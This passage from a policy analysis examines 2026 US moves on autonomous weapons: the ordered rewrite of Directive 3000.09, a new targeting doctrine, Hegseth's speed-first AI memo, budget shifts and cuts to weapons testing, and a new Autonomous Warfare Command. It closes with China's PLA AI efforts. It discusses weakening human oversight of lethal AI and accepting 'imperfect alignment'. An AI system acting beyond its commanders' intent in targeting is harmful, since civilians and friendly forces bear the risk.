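Senior officials had not confirmed by March 2026 whether the United States has or is developing lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. They have said only that the country may be compelled to develop them if its competitors do. There is no known public count of approvals, refusals or waivers, and the yearly reports Congress now requires go to its defense committees.

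An outsider therefore can't tell whether the review has stopped dangerous weapons, improved them, or rarely had one to consider. The Pentagon may have avoided the review in many cases by keeping an operator in charge of target selection. If so, the directive would have discouraged autonomous weapons without anyone rejecting one, and there would be no record of that effect.

### The 2023 revision

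The 2023 revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24. It added the ethical principles, the flow chart and a working group that advises the services on whether a weapon needs the senior review. Advocates and experts told Breaking Defense that the revision clarified the process without imposing major new limits, and Horowitz called it "not a major policy change".

The Pentagon's 2012 rule defined an autonomous weapon as one that could act "without further intervention by a human operator", as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists. The 2023 version drops the word "human", but this probably doesn't change the meaning, since the new version defines an operator as a person.

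### What Trump ordered

The order to rewrite the directive is one paragraph of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June. It sets the 90-day deadline and the yearly review, and it requires the update to encourage the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command and to fit the memorandum's wider AI policy.

Much of that policy is about speed. Agencies must remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and make the most advanced AI models available to national security staff "without delay". The memorandum replaced one from the Biden administration, and Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a decisive shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption.

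Someone could also use parts of the memorandum to defend strict rules. It requires AI to be reliable and controllable, calls for rigorous testing, and orders standard testing methods within 120 days. But it defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed", which an operator on the loop could satisfy. Its section on accountability covers free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy, but not human judgment over the use of force. The memorandum mentions human oversight only when criticizing America's competitors for neglecting it.

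Reviewing the directive every year could also make the approval process less predictable. Weapons often take years to develop, so the Navy's drone might pass its first review under one version of the directive and face its second under another. The yearly review could let the Pentagon tighten a rule after an accident, or relax one that was holding up a favored program.

The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. In July, Just Security described the update as pending, and searches in early December found no revised version. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished the update without publishing it. It published the 2023 version, but the memorandum also required a classified annex, so part of the new policy may be secret. Planning for the Autonomous Warfare Command has continued, and Vincent reports that officials want it to begin operating by October 2027.

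### The new targeting doctrine

The Pentagon had already changed a separate set of rules, its joint targeting doctrine, which guides how military staffs find, choose and attack targets. It approved the new version in April 2026 but didn't publish it, and the change became public only when Bloomberg described it on 25 June. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) summarizes Bloomberg's report. Under the existing procedures a human operator starts each action, whereas the new doctrine envisages systems in which AI starts some steps while a person supervises.

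Wondrasek (2026), in a technology company's blog post titled *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, quotes more of the doctrine's wording. The doctrine describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" as an evolution from today's "human in the loop" systems, and predicts that AI will "increase the tempo of operations". It also warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight and says that AI raises "serious moral and legal dilemmas", but Wondrasek notes that it offers no ethical guidelines for resolving them.

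The quoted words don't establish Wondrasek's conclusion that people will now monitor strikes that AI initiates. An "action" in targeting might be firing a missile, but it might also be pointing a satellite at a suspicious building or adding a truck to a list for an analyst to check. Letting software start either of those last two steps is much less serious than letting it open fire. A defense official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI tools do not select and strike targets on their own, and that military leaders still make every decision to use force. The Joint Staff, which supports the country's top military officers, said the revision came from several years of work and drew on lessons from past operations.

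Until the Pentagon releases the text, nobody outside the department can check which steps the doctrine lets AI start. The change still matters because the doctrine covers software that Directive 3000.09 leaves out. If AI finds a target, ranks it and prepares the attack before anyone reviews its work, the person who approves the strike sees only the end of the process.

### Gallego's objections

A week after Trump's order, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a hurried rewrite. Gallego (2026) argues mainly from military self-interest. Weaker safeguards could lead autonomous weapons to hit American troops, allied forces or civilians in countries that host American bases. An allied or host government might respond by closing its bases or airspace to US forces. An enemy hoping for that result could try to cause such an accident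 by fooling a weapon that the Pentagon had fielded too quickly.

For example, if an enemy worked out which shapes the Navy's drone identifies as a missile launcher, it could disguise its own launchers and leave an object with one of those shapes near an allied convoy. One wrong strike might damage the American position more than the drone could ever make up for. In terms of the earlier games, Gallego thinks weak testing puts the United States in game 3, where racing backfires whatever the rival does.

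Gallego also doubted that 90 days was long enough to study these risks, and asked what would protect troops and civilians if the new version shortened testing. The letter contained six questions for Hegseth, with answers due by 26 June. One was whether the Pentagon briefs allies when it places autonomous weapons in their territory or moves them through it. Another was whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon body that works on these weapons, has any staff dedicated to reducing civilian harm.

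The letter gives no evidence that the Pentagon planned to shorten testing, and Trump's memorandum calls for more than one kind of test. But the 90-day deadline and the order to remove barriers make the worry about rushed testing reasonable. Rushed testing would also make it harder to justify the confidence in AI that some commanders consider necessary. Admiral Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, expects that AI may one day determine which targets to hit, but he told an audience that people must first have confidence that it will "deliver violence only where we intend", SecurityWeek reported.

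### Do the old definitions still work?

There is also a good case for revising the directive. CSIS argues that the directive's definitions focus on the drone or missile, while more of the important decisions now happen in software that combines sensor data, selects targets, and determines when and what to strike. CSIS wants the Pentagon to treat the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system in its own right.

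Suppose instead that the Navy has software on a command ship that finds thirty launchers in satellite images, ranks them, and assigns a drone to each. An officer glances at the list and approves all thirty with one click. The drones are semi-autonomous because each attacks only the launcher the officer approved, and the software isn't a weapon under the current approach. The Navy could therefore skip the senior review, even though the software did most of the choosing. The drone in the original example would have needed two rounds of approval to attack a single launcher.

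A wider definition would let reviewers look for mistakes made before anyone sees the target. Wondrasek cites Craig Douglas Albert, who argued in War on the Rocks that an error early in the kill chain is hard to spot later, and Eli Talbert, who has proposed safeguards for that kind of software. An analyst would find the target, and a separate commander would authorize the attack. The software would hide its confidence score until the analyst had recorded an initial judgment, and the analyst would have to write a one-sentence reason. These steps would take seconds or minutes and would leave a record for investigators.

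Just Security is more cautious, recommending tighter definitions in the directive but no overhaul. It argues that people already use terms such as "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and "agentic warfare" interchangeably, and that this confusion could lead to dangerous mistakes in deployment.

CSIS is right about the gap, but closing it would be difficult. Every US combatant command already uses Maven. If all such software counted as a weapon, the three officials might get so many requests that they approved them without much thought. They would also have to decide which software updates were large enough to need a new review. A definition that covered only software that assigns targets to weapons would be easier to apply, but programmers could avoid it by splitting the work between several programs.

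Gallego and CSIS disagree less than they seem to. Gallego's first question to Hegseth is how the new directive will prevent friendly fire caused by the recommendations of decision-support software, which the current directive barely covers. A careful revision could address this concern and fix the definitions, but if the Pentagon rushes, it could widen the definitions while weakening the reviews that enforce them.

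### The five questions

The directive binds every part of the Defense Department, including the military services and the commands that fight wars. It doesn't bind the CIA or any foreign army. Sales of autonomous weapons to other countries go through a separate approval process.

The Pentagon's rule forbids fielding certain autonomous weapons without approval, and using them outside the terms of that approval. It doesn't ban any type of weapon outright, including weapons that hunt people. The officials who grant approval can approve whatever they judge to be lawful, well tested and open to enough human judgment.

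The officials who review autonomous weapons all work in the department that wants them. Congress learns of changes and waivers but has no vote on individual weapons, and the public has no way to follow a case. A rival government would have even less reason to trust the process.

The rule requires the United States to spend time and money on testing and review, but not to give up any weapon. A year's delay to a useful drone could matter in an arms race, but the delay might be well worth it if the drone would otherwise have attacked its own side.

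No public evidence shows that the directive's review process has ever stopped a weapon that commanders badly wanted. The directive has survived three changes of president since 2012, but mostly while autonomous weapons were less useful than they are now. The revision Trump ordered is a harder test. If the two reviews and the testing rules remain intact after it, that will be better evidence of the directive's strength than its survival over the first fourteen years.

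## The American build-up since January 2026

On 9 January 2026, five months before Trump ordered a new version of Directive 3000.09, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to treat military AI as a race. His six-page strategy memo came from the Department of War (2026), a secondary name that Trump gave the Defense Department in 2025. The memo's main principle is that "speed wins", and it covers everything from office software to attacks.

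### Seven projects and a board to clear the way

Hegseth chose seven "pace-setting projects" to show the rest of the department how fast it should move.

- *Swarm Forge* pairs elite combat units with technology companies to find and test new ways of fighting with AI and against it.
- *Agent Network* develops AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, for managing battles "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".
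- *Ender's Foundry* builds AI simulations of combat. The name presumably comes from the novel *Ender's Game*, whose hero commands a real war that he takes for a simulation.
- *Open Arsenal* aims to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years".
- *Project Grant* concerns deterrence, but the description is too vague to show what it will build.
- *GenAI.mil* gives leading commercial AI models to the department's three million civilian and military staff.
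- *Enterprise Agents* applies AI agents to office work.

Each project has a single leader, who reports progress every month and had six months to give users a first demonstration. Every service, command and agency had 30 days to name at least three projects of its own to start soon after these.

Agent Network matters most for human control because it covers the kill chain, which ends in an attack. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* announced its launch. People have weeks to correct a campaign plan drafted by an agent, but they may have only seconds when an agent matches weapons to targets. Hegseth's memo does not specify which steps a person must approve.

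The memo would also reduce the approvals that slow new systems down. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. Hegseth wants to eliminate "blockers to" data sharing, hiring, and testing and certification, among other things. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that testing is itself one of the blockers, although the literal wording could mean removing obstacles to testing.

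Directive 3000.09 is not a statute either, and the memo doesn't exempt it from the board's power. The directive has its own waiver procedure, which goes through the deputy secretary, and it is unclear whether that procedure or the board's power would prevail. Congress would still have to be told of a waiver, because a statute requires it.

Another order requires the Pentagon to be able to deploy the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release. Old models can be a handicap, but a month is a short time to learn how a new one fails. The directive's rule about retesting after software changes doesn't apply if the model runs inside targeting software that the Pentagon doesn't classify as a weapon.

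### What "imperfect alignment" means

Hegseth writes in his memo that the department must accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of ...". AI researchers use "alignment" to mean making a system pursue the goals its makers intend. If Hegseth means this, he accepts that some military AI will do things its commanders didn't want, because getting it late would be worse. But in large organizations, "alignment" also means getting every office to agree on a plan. Hegseth could mean that instead, since the memo doesn't define the word and the sentence comes between a call to measure adoption rates and an order to track the speed of deployment.

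If Hegseth meant the behavior of AI systems, the claim is reasonable for a program that drafts supply orders, where mistakes do little harm and delay wastes time. It is much harder to defend for the Navy's hypothetical drone, which might mistake a crane truck for a missile launcher. Hegseth does not distinguish between the two cases or estimate either risk.

The memo also requires officials to measure success by how quickly they deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions. The public text doesn't require them to count malfunctions, misidentified targets or civilian deaths, although a classified annex may. A project leader who reports on speed every month but never on errors has a reason to care more about speed.

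### What the strategy leaves out

Earlier strategies also pushed for speed. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) counts the new strategy as the third AI-acceleration strategy in four years and notes that the Biden administration also sought rapid adoption of commercial models in its 2023 version. The new strategy has more specific projects but doesn't mention ethical use. It also leaves out the human judgment standard, the protection of civilians, the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI and Directive 3000.09, which incorporated those principles in its 2023 revision.

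Hegseth addresses "Responsible AI" under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". He bans models with ideological "tuning" and demands contracts that allow "any lawful use", the term at the center of the Pentagon's later dispute with the AI company Anthropic. Responsible AI here means that a model gives objective answers and its maker doesn't restrict the military's lawful use of it.

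Leaving a principle out of a strategy does not repeal it, but Defense One raises the concern that commanders will interpret the older standards differently or ignore them. Defense One calls the older standard "meaningful human control", but the directive requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment". Hegseth also ordered the chief AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memo, an order that officials who want looser rules can cite.

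### From $226 million to $54.6 billion

The Pentagon has requested a large budget increase for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the body Senator Gallego asked about. The group replaced Replicator, an earlier program for fielding cheap drones in large numbers. Jules Hurst, the acting comptroller, calls it a "pathfinder" that looks for the best technology and works on integrating it (Breaking Defense, 2026). The group received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026. For fiscal 2027, which began in October, the Pentagon requested up to $54.6 billion, according to DefenseScoop (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) describes this as apparently the largest one-year increase for any defense program or office. Requests for drones and defenses against them total more than $74 billion, triple the 2026 level according to ExecutiveGov.

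Most of the group's money appears to fall under a heading called Drone Dominance, which the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) divides into five parts:

| Drone Dominance, 2027 request | Billion dollars |
|---|---|
| Buying uncrewed systems for air, land and sea | 16.9 |
| Defending more than 250 sites against drones | 14.4 |
| Logistics under attack | 13.5 |
| Software that lets machines work together | 4.5 |
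| Staff, training and exercises | 4.3 |

More than a quarter of the total is for stopping other people's drones. The document puts drones that soldiers steer by remote control under the same heading as drones that choose their own targets. It gives no figure for how many of the new machines could do the latter, so the $53.6 billion isn't a measure of spending on autonomous weapons.

The same document includes requests for $46 billion for AI infrastructure, $500 million for the pace-setting projects and $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence", whose details are secret.

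The Pentagon may not get all this money. The entire Drone Dominance request is part of $350 billion in "mandatory" funding that the Pentagon wants Congress to provide through budget reconciliation, according to the Congressional Research Service. Reconciliation lets the Senate pass a bill by a simple majority, outside the regular yearly budget. Novelly (2026) reports in *‘A terrible risk’* that by June, Senate appropriators were doubtful about another such bill for defense.

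In November the Senate Appropriations Committee objected to the whole approach of relying on one-time money. Its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* argues that such money can't give manufacturers the steady orders they need. It adds that the Pentagon had committed only half of its previous reconciliation money almost a year after Congress approved it.

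*Defense, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the bill, names drones as a priority. The bill moves nearly $69 billion of the one-time request into regular funding. Munitions contracts appear to take $40.6 billion of that and missile defense $9.4 billion. That would leave about $19 billion for everything else, far less than the request for Drone Dominance alone. Without a reconciliation bill, the autonomy group will probably receive only a fraction of the $54.6 billion.

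### Two-thirds less for testing

The same budget would shrink the office that checks whether weapons work. Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after failures that included deadly malfunctions of the M16 rifle in combat, as POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* recounts. The office oversees tests that the military services carry out, and its assessments are independent of the people who want the weapon. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) sets out its budget:

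| Testing office | 2026, million dollars | 2027 request, million dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Operational testing | 151.5 | 101.4 |
| Live-fire testing | 108.1 | 11.0 |
| Test activities and analyses | 76.5 | 0 |
| Total | 336.1 | 112.4 |

In 2026 the testing office had about 50% more money than the autonomy group. Under the 2027 request, the group would get 486 times as much as the office. The comparison overstates the imbalance, because the services also pay for tests and some of the Drone Dominance money is for testing software. But the organizations that build and buy the drones would run that testing.

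The cuts began in May 2025, when Hegseth ordered the office to lose more than half its staff. He called some of its work "redundant" and "nonessential" and argued that the office was slowing the delivery of good weapons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. POGO, a watchdog group, reports that the office then dropped 99 programs from its oversight list.

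Some of the complaint may have been fair. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by Congress's auditors at GAO, found that the reorganization streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and had to oversee weapons they didn't know enough about. The office had 173 programs on its oversight list in 2025. Its staff told GAO that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented flaws. They also feared that the services would avoid some tests by using a faster route for buying weapons.

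This matters for Directive 3000.09, which relies on realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. The three officials who approve an autonomous weapon can judge it only on the evidence they are given. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the Senate's draft defense bill would give the testing office the added job of checking that autonomous systems work as expected against such enemies. An office with a third of its former budget would struggle to do that well.

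### A command for autonomous warfare

Hegseth first planned a modest step, a "sub-unified command" that would sit beneath one of the existing combatant commands. In April he told the House Armed Services Committee that the Pentagon would soon announce it, according to Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon’s New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026).

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee went further with a draft defense bill that would require a robotics and autonomous systems command. The command would train forces, write doctrine and make sure different machines work together, and a four-star general would lead it (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*). On 1 July Hegseth put uncrewed systems under a single manager who reports directly to him (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*).

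On 30 September, in a speech at the Marine Corps base at Quantico, Hegseth announced a full Autonomous Warfare Command with "service-like authorities". Combatant commands mostly use forces that the Army, Navy and other services have trained and equipped. This one would also have some of the services' own powers, much as Special Operations Command buys some of its own equipment. Vincent (2026) reports in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that Hegseth wants to "fuse procurement with operations at scale". *Hegseth Unveils Six Major Initiatives at Quantico Speech* (2026), a reposted Pentagon release, calls the new command the fastest peacetime operational shift in modern military history and reports that the Pentagon has sent thousands of robotic systems to the Middle East for the war with Iran. Two weeks after the speech, Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries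 discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service will have its own component of the command.

A team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare all this. It is named after the 1415 battle in which English longbowmen beat a larger French army in heavy armor. Owen West, a former Marine and energy trader, leads the team with Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief who has developed uncrewed systems.

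Under their memo of 30 November, the team was to send guidance to the armed forces by 4 December, consult Congress about the command's powers by 31 December, and send Trump a nominee for commander by 7 January. The command should begin operating by 1 October 2027. Congress must authorize a new combatant command, but according to Vincent, West and Strasiser wrote that Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress doesn't pass a law. Congress may therefore have less leverage over the command than this requirement suggests.

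### Easier to control, or only faster?

Putting autonomous systems under one commander could help control them. The services now have separate drone programs, so a year after the Army discovers a fault, the Navy may still not know about it. A single command could train every operator to the same standard and collect reports of every failure. Congress would also know which commander to call to testify after an accident.

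None of that happens automatically, and the plans so far are mostly about speed. West and Strasiser will measure success by how quickly a problem in the field gets a working solution that the military can expand, according to *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). They write that "urgency does not excuse imprecision", a better principle than the January memo's, but they give no measure of precision. The mission statement in their November memo covers adaptation, combat power and cost, but not human judgment.

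The larger problem is that the command would request weapons, buy them and use them in battle. Engineers could fix the problems soldiers report sooner, but the process would also lose people who might have objected. The senior review under Directive 3000.09 and the testing office would remain, but the Pentagon is rewriting the rules for that review and shrinking the office. The command would make control easier if someone outside it had to see its failure reports and could halt a weapon.

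Hegseth's choice of advisers gives little reassurance on this point. The directors of Project Meridian, which will identify the technologies the military needs for future wars, include Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Palmer Luckey of the drone maker Anduril. Both know the technology well, but their companies could profit from the project's choices.

### The case for speed

The Pentagon's argument is strongest over Taiwan. A Chinese invasion fleet would cross roughly 100 miles of water, while most American reinforcements would have to cross the Pacific. Admiral Samuel Paparo, as commander of US forces in the region, said in 2024 that he wanted to turn the strait into an "unmanned hellscape" to hold off the invasion until more forces arrived. Thousands of cheap armed drones might do that, provided they could attack without an operator's approval under heavy jamming. The drones would also have to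 exist before the crisis, because weapons the United States hasn't built can't deter China. On this view, delaying them two years for extra testing would make war more likely during that time, and a war over Taiwan could kill far more people than a faulty drone.

The second argument comes from the war in Ukraine. Hegseth said at Quantico that its lesson is the need for a system "that maximizes the ability to adapt", not the superiority of any one drone. If an enemy changes its jamming every few weeks, a drone may be obsolete by the time it passes a long series of tests. Early users find faults that no test range would reveal, and an army that starts late has to discover them in combat.

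Cost matters as well. The 2027 request includes 1,429 Patriot interceptors for the Army at $6.1 billion, or about $4.3 million each. An enemy that attacks with $40,000 drones spends less than a hundredth as much per shot and can keep attacking until the interceptors run out. Cheap defensive drones would lower the defender's costs, and Lieutenant General Steven Whitney of the Joint Staff told DefenseScoop that the US must learn from Ukraine's use of drones against drones. An article in The Cipher Brief adds that machines keep soldiers out of danger and don't tire, so they can keep up pressure when an enemy would otherwise have time to recover, though the commander remains responsible for what they do.

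This case has support outside Hegseth's circle. The Senate appropriators who objected to the funding method also complain that the military buys new technology too slowly and hasn't fully absorbed the lessons of recent wars.

### The critics' reply

Few of the critics want the Pentagon to stop. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group ARI, accepts that autonomy is valuable for processing data, speeding up command decisions and operating when communications fail. It argues that the same advantages carry great risk, and that Congress should set a legal minimum of human involvement in decisions to kill, partly to keep the military effective. The Cipher Brief also published a more critical article, which reports a fear that the Pentagon's requirement for senior approval is only a temporary safeguard that the speed of machine warfare could eliminate.

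The Taiwan argument also supports only part of the policy. Warships in a strait are large, distinctive and mostly far from civilians, so they are among the easier targets for an autonomous weapon. An army could accept such weapons there and still insist on human approval in a city. In his memo, Hegseth favors speed without limiting it to places where the case for it is good.

Ukraine's experience can also be used to argue for testing. Its drone makers get rapid feedback because their customers are at war every day. American forces now get some of that feedback in the Middle East, but they may learn little about China's jamming and decoys from facing Iran's. Without a war over Taiwan, realistic tests against an inventive opponent are the closest substitute. Such tests also matter for deterrence, because American drones won't deter China if it suspects they would fail on the first day of a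 war in the strait.

Safety checks are also probably not the main thing holding the Pentagon back. The appropriators blame unstable budgets and limited factory capacity. The department also took almost a year to commit half of its extra money, and smaller testing budgets won't fix such delays. Restoring the testing office to its 2026 budget would cost about $224 million, or 0.4 percent of the request for the autonomy group.

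## What China's military is building and how its leaders see the risks

The Pentagon's case for speed depends partly on how fast China is moving. China's leaders say openly that they want AI throughout the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and the PLA advertises online for some of the software it wants. It is much harder to find out what PLA units can already do with AI.

### Intelligentized warfare

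Chinese officers call war organized around AI "intelligentized warfare". Software would combine reports from satellites, radars and drones, advise commanders, and control much of the uncrewed force. Xi Jinping wants a world-class military by the middle of the century, and in 2020 he put "intelligentization" last of three steps for modernizing the PLA. The first, mechanization, gives it modern ships, aircraft and tanks. The second, informatization, links them, so that a destroyer can use what a distant aircraft's radar has detected. That produces more data than officers can read, and the third step is to let AI sort it. A program might pick out one enemy frigate among hundreds of ships and propose which missile battery should fire at it.

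Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed more than 100 articles from journals and newspapers with PLA ties to learn how officers understand this goal. The writers focused on using AI to speed up the kill chain, and they also often discussed logistics. PLA Daily, the army's official newspaper, ran one or two articles a month on AI in kill chains. Major General Zeng Haiqing described "instant kills" by systems that can see, understand, learn and think. Fu Wanjuan, a professor at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, wrote that the aim is to open a "generational gap" with the armies of developed countries. The Washington Times (2026) reported that another article in PLA Daily called the future of air war "inevitably intelligentized".

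These articles show what officers are allowed to say in public, but Wang and colleagues warn that journals can be a poor guide to what the army does. China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, which the government released in March 2026, has more authority. EUCLERA, a project on Chinese legal reform, translated it as *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*. In Part Fifteen, on the armed forces, the government promises to "fast-track the development of unmanned, intelligent combat forces and counter-capabilities". It also promises "an intelligent military system" and better ways for the army to adopt civilian technology. Tang writes in *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power* that no earlier plan under Xi had mentioned unmanned and intelligent warfare.

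Tang also finds signs of frustration in the plan. It repeats the previous plan's order to modernize military theory, which suggests that the leadership is unhappy with the results so far. Bringing civilian firms into military work has been official policy for years, yet the plan still calls for special "green channels" to get their technology into the army. Chinascope's *Theoretical, Strategic, and Operational Foundations of Intelligentized Warfare* summarizes a PLA Daily article that says theory must improve through repeated practical tests. The PLA seems to be buying tools for a way of fighting that it is still developing.

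### Displayed, tested and fielded

China's military parade in September 2025 featured uncrewed ground vehicles, underwater and aerial drones, and autonomous combat aircraft that would fly beside piloted jets, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. Viewers could not tell from the parade whether the drones choose their own targets.

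The US Department of War's latest annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), found that the AI features China advertised with its new weapons in 2024 were either "aspirational" or "modest". The uncrewed systems generally still needed people to program fixed targets in advance, steer them remotely or give them extensive instructions. The report also says that the PLA is still working out its doctrine for intelligentized warfare.

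The Pentagon, which wrote this assessment, asks Congress for money to counter China, so it has a reason to exaggerate the threat. That makes its low opinion of Chinese AI more believable. But the report's preface praises the improvement in relations under Trump, which suggests the Pentagon may also have a reason to play the threat down. The bigger problem is that the report mostly describes 2024, and AI has improved greatly since then.

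Reuters reviewed hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records in an investigation that Taipei Times (2025) reprinted. Reuters could not establish whether all the products mentioned in these records existed. Its findings and the Pentagon's give a rough picture of how far China has developed each kind of system.

| System | Public evidence | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Combat drones that fly with piloted jets | Shown in the September 2025 parade | Displayed |
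| P60, a self-driving support vehicle that uses DeepSeek's AI | Unveiled by the state arms maker Norinco in February 2025 | Displayed |
| Drone swarms launched from aircraft | Equipment shown at the Zhuhai air show in November 2024 | Displayed |
| Robot dogs that scout in packs and clear explosives | PLA request for bids in November 2024, outcome unknown | Requested |
| Battle-planning software | Results reported by researchers at Xi'an Technological University | Tested by its makers |
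| Armed robot dogs | Images of military drills in state media | Tested |
| WZ-9 Divine Eagle, a large drone | Intermittent flights from a South China Sea base in December 2024 | Partly fielded |
| AI tools for hacking | Use by state-linked hackers for scouting networks and deceiving people | In use |

None of this evidence shows a Chinese weapon in service that uses modern AI to choose its own targets. The WZ-9 is close to regular service, but its flights don't show how autonomous it is. The army seems to want more autonomy in its drones. Two dozen of the tenders and patents that Reuters saw showed attempts to make drones recognize and track targets and work in formation with little human help. One patent, from Beihang University, describes using DeepSeek's AI to help a swarm deal with small drones and light aircraft.

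The planning software shows how a decision-support system can work too fast for people to check, even when they formally make the decisions. The researchers say it assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, which would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters couldn't verify this. If it is true, an officer who spent one minute checking each scenario would need almost seven days, so in practice the officer would have to trust the program's summary.

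### Nine thousand requests for AI

The PLA publishes many requests for bids because it wants to reach companies that have never worked for it. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024 to examine what the PLA wants. The researchers found the requests with keyword searches and a language model, which also translated them into English. They then read a large subset themselves and checked the translations against the Chinese.

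The requests for AI covered every domain of war, including space and cyberspace. Most of the targeting requests concerned finding, identifying and tracking things, especially ships and submarines. Several were for AI that recognizes submarines from sonar recordings. One was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for software that would predict political unrest from news and social media, or for a library of faces and voices for making deepfakes.

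Many of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, so they were probably for experiments. The PLA may expect most of them to fail and hope to learn something from the rest. American forces try out a lot of software in the same way, and the results of a similar search of their contracts might look just as alarming.

The study has several limitations. It leaves out secret requests, which probably cover the most sensitive weapons, and the researchers found no request for a major weapons system. They left most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles for later work, so the study covers decision support more fully than autonomous weapons. Their definition of "AI-related" is broad enough to include virtual reality and data storage. The requests are no longer online and the researchers don't cite individual ones, so outsiders can't easily check their reading. Above all,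 as Probasco and colleagues acknowledge, the requests don't show whether a supplier delivered anything that worked or whether a unit adopted it.

Contract awards are a step closer to adoption because they show that the PLA found a supplier. In another study, CSET counted 2,857 AI-related awards from the same two years, which went to 1,560 organizations. More than three-quarters of these organizations won a single contract, and only 338 won more. The PLA is reaching many new suppliers, but eleven of the fifteen most successful were traditional ones, either state-owned companies or research institutions with defense ties.

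### Commercial models and American chips

DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose AI models anyone can download, has become popular with military buyers. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of procurement documents for tools based on its models over six months of 2025. They are a tiny share of the notices on the procurement platform, which posts about 25,000 a day. Still, DeepSeek is well ahead of its Chinese competitors. Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders that indicated use of its models and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen.

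PLA researchers like DeepSeek's models because they need less computing power and run on Chinese chips. A small model can also run on a drone, so it keeps working when jamming cuts the radio link. Much of the demand is for routine work. In August 2025 one unit wanted a DeepSeek system for translation, writing documents, answering questions, analyzing flight paths and comparing images, according to McFaul and Bresnick in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. Another request, which the same model could also serve, was for a system to command a "cluster" of uncrewed vehicles.

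Some suppliers may not be reliable. Shanxi 100 Trust, an IT firm, won one of the largest PLA contracts for DeepSeek tools. In February 2026 the PLA banned it from military contracts for a year because it had submitted false bidding documents, according to *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (2026). A company that falsifies a bid might also falsify a test result, which would be especially dangerous with software whose faults are hard to see.

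US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China may be the firmest limit on the PLA's AI. McGuire estimates that China will produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. Senior Colonel Zhu Qichao of the National University of Defense Technology told Reuters in 2024 that the controls had affected its research "to some degree". Military-linked researchers still seek the restricted chips. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100s, and Reuters found 35 recent patent applications from military-linked institutions that mentioned Nvidia's A100 and 15 that mentioned Huawei's alternative. The controls slow China down, but China did not choose them, so they don't show whether it is willing to limit itself. They also do less to stop China from developing targeting software for small drones, which needs far less computing power than a leading language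 model.

### Party control cuts both ways

Fear of losing command of the army gives the Communist Party its own reason to be careful with autonomous weapons. Part Fifteen of the five-year plan opens with the party's "absolute leadership" over the armed forces and the ultimate responsibility of Xi as chairman of the Central Military Commission. Liao and Arostegui (2026), in *Can the 15th Five-Year Plan Fix the People's Liberation Army's Procurement Bottlenecks?*, count absolute command among Xi's core priorities. PLA units have a political commissar as well as a commander, partly to keep the troops loyal.

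Software that picks a target in two seconds leaves no time for the commissar or anyone more senior to object. A leader who wants every important order to come from the party therefore has a reason to keep people in the loop, regardless of any concern about civilian deaths. This is an inference from party doctrine, though. The plan calls for absolute party leadership and intelligent combat forces within a page of each other, and nothing in it suggests that the two might conflict.

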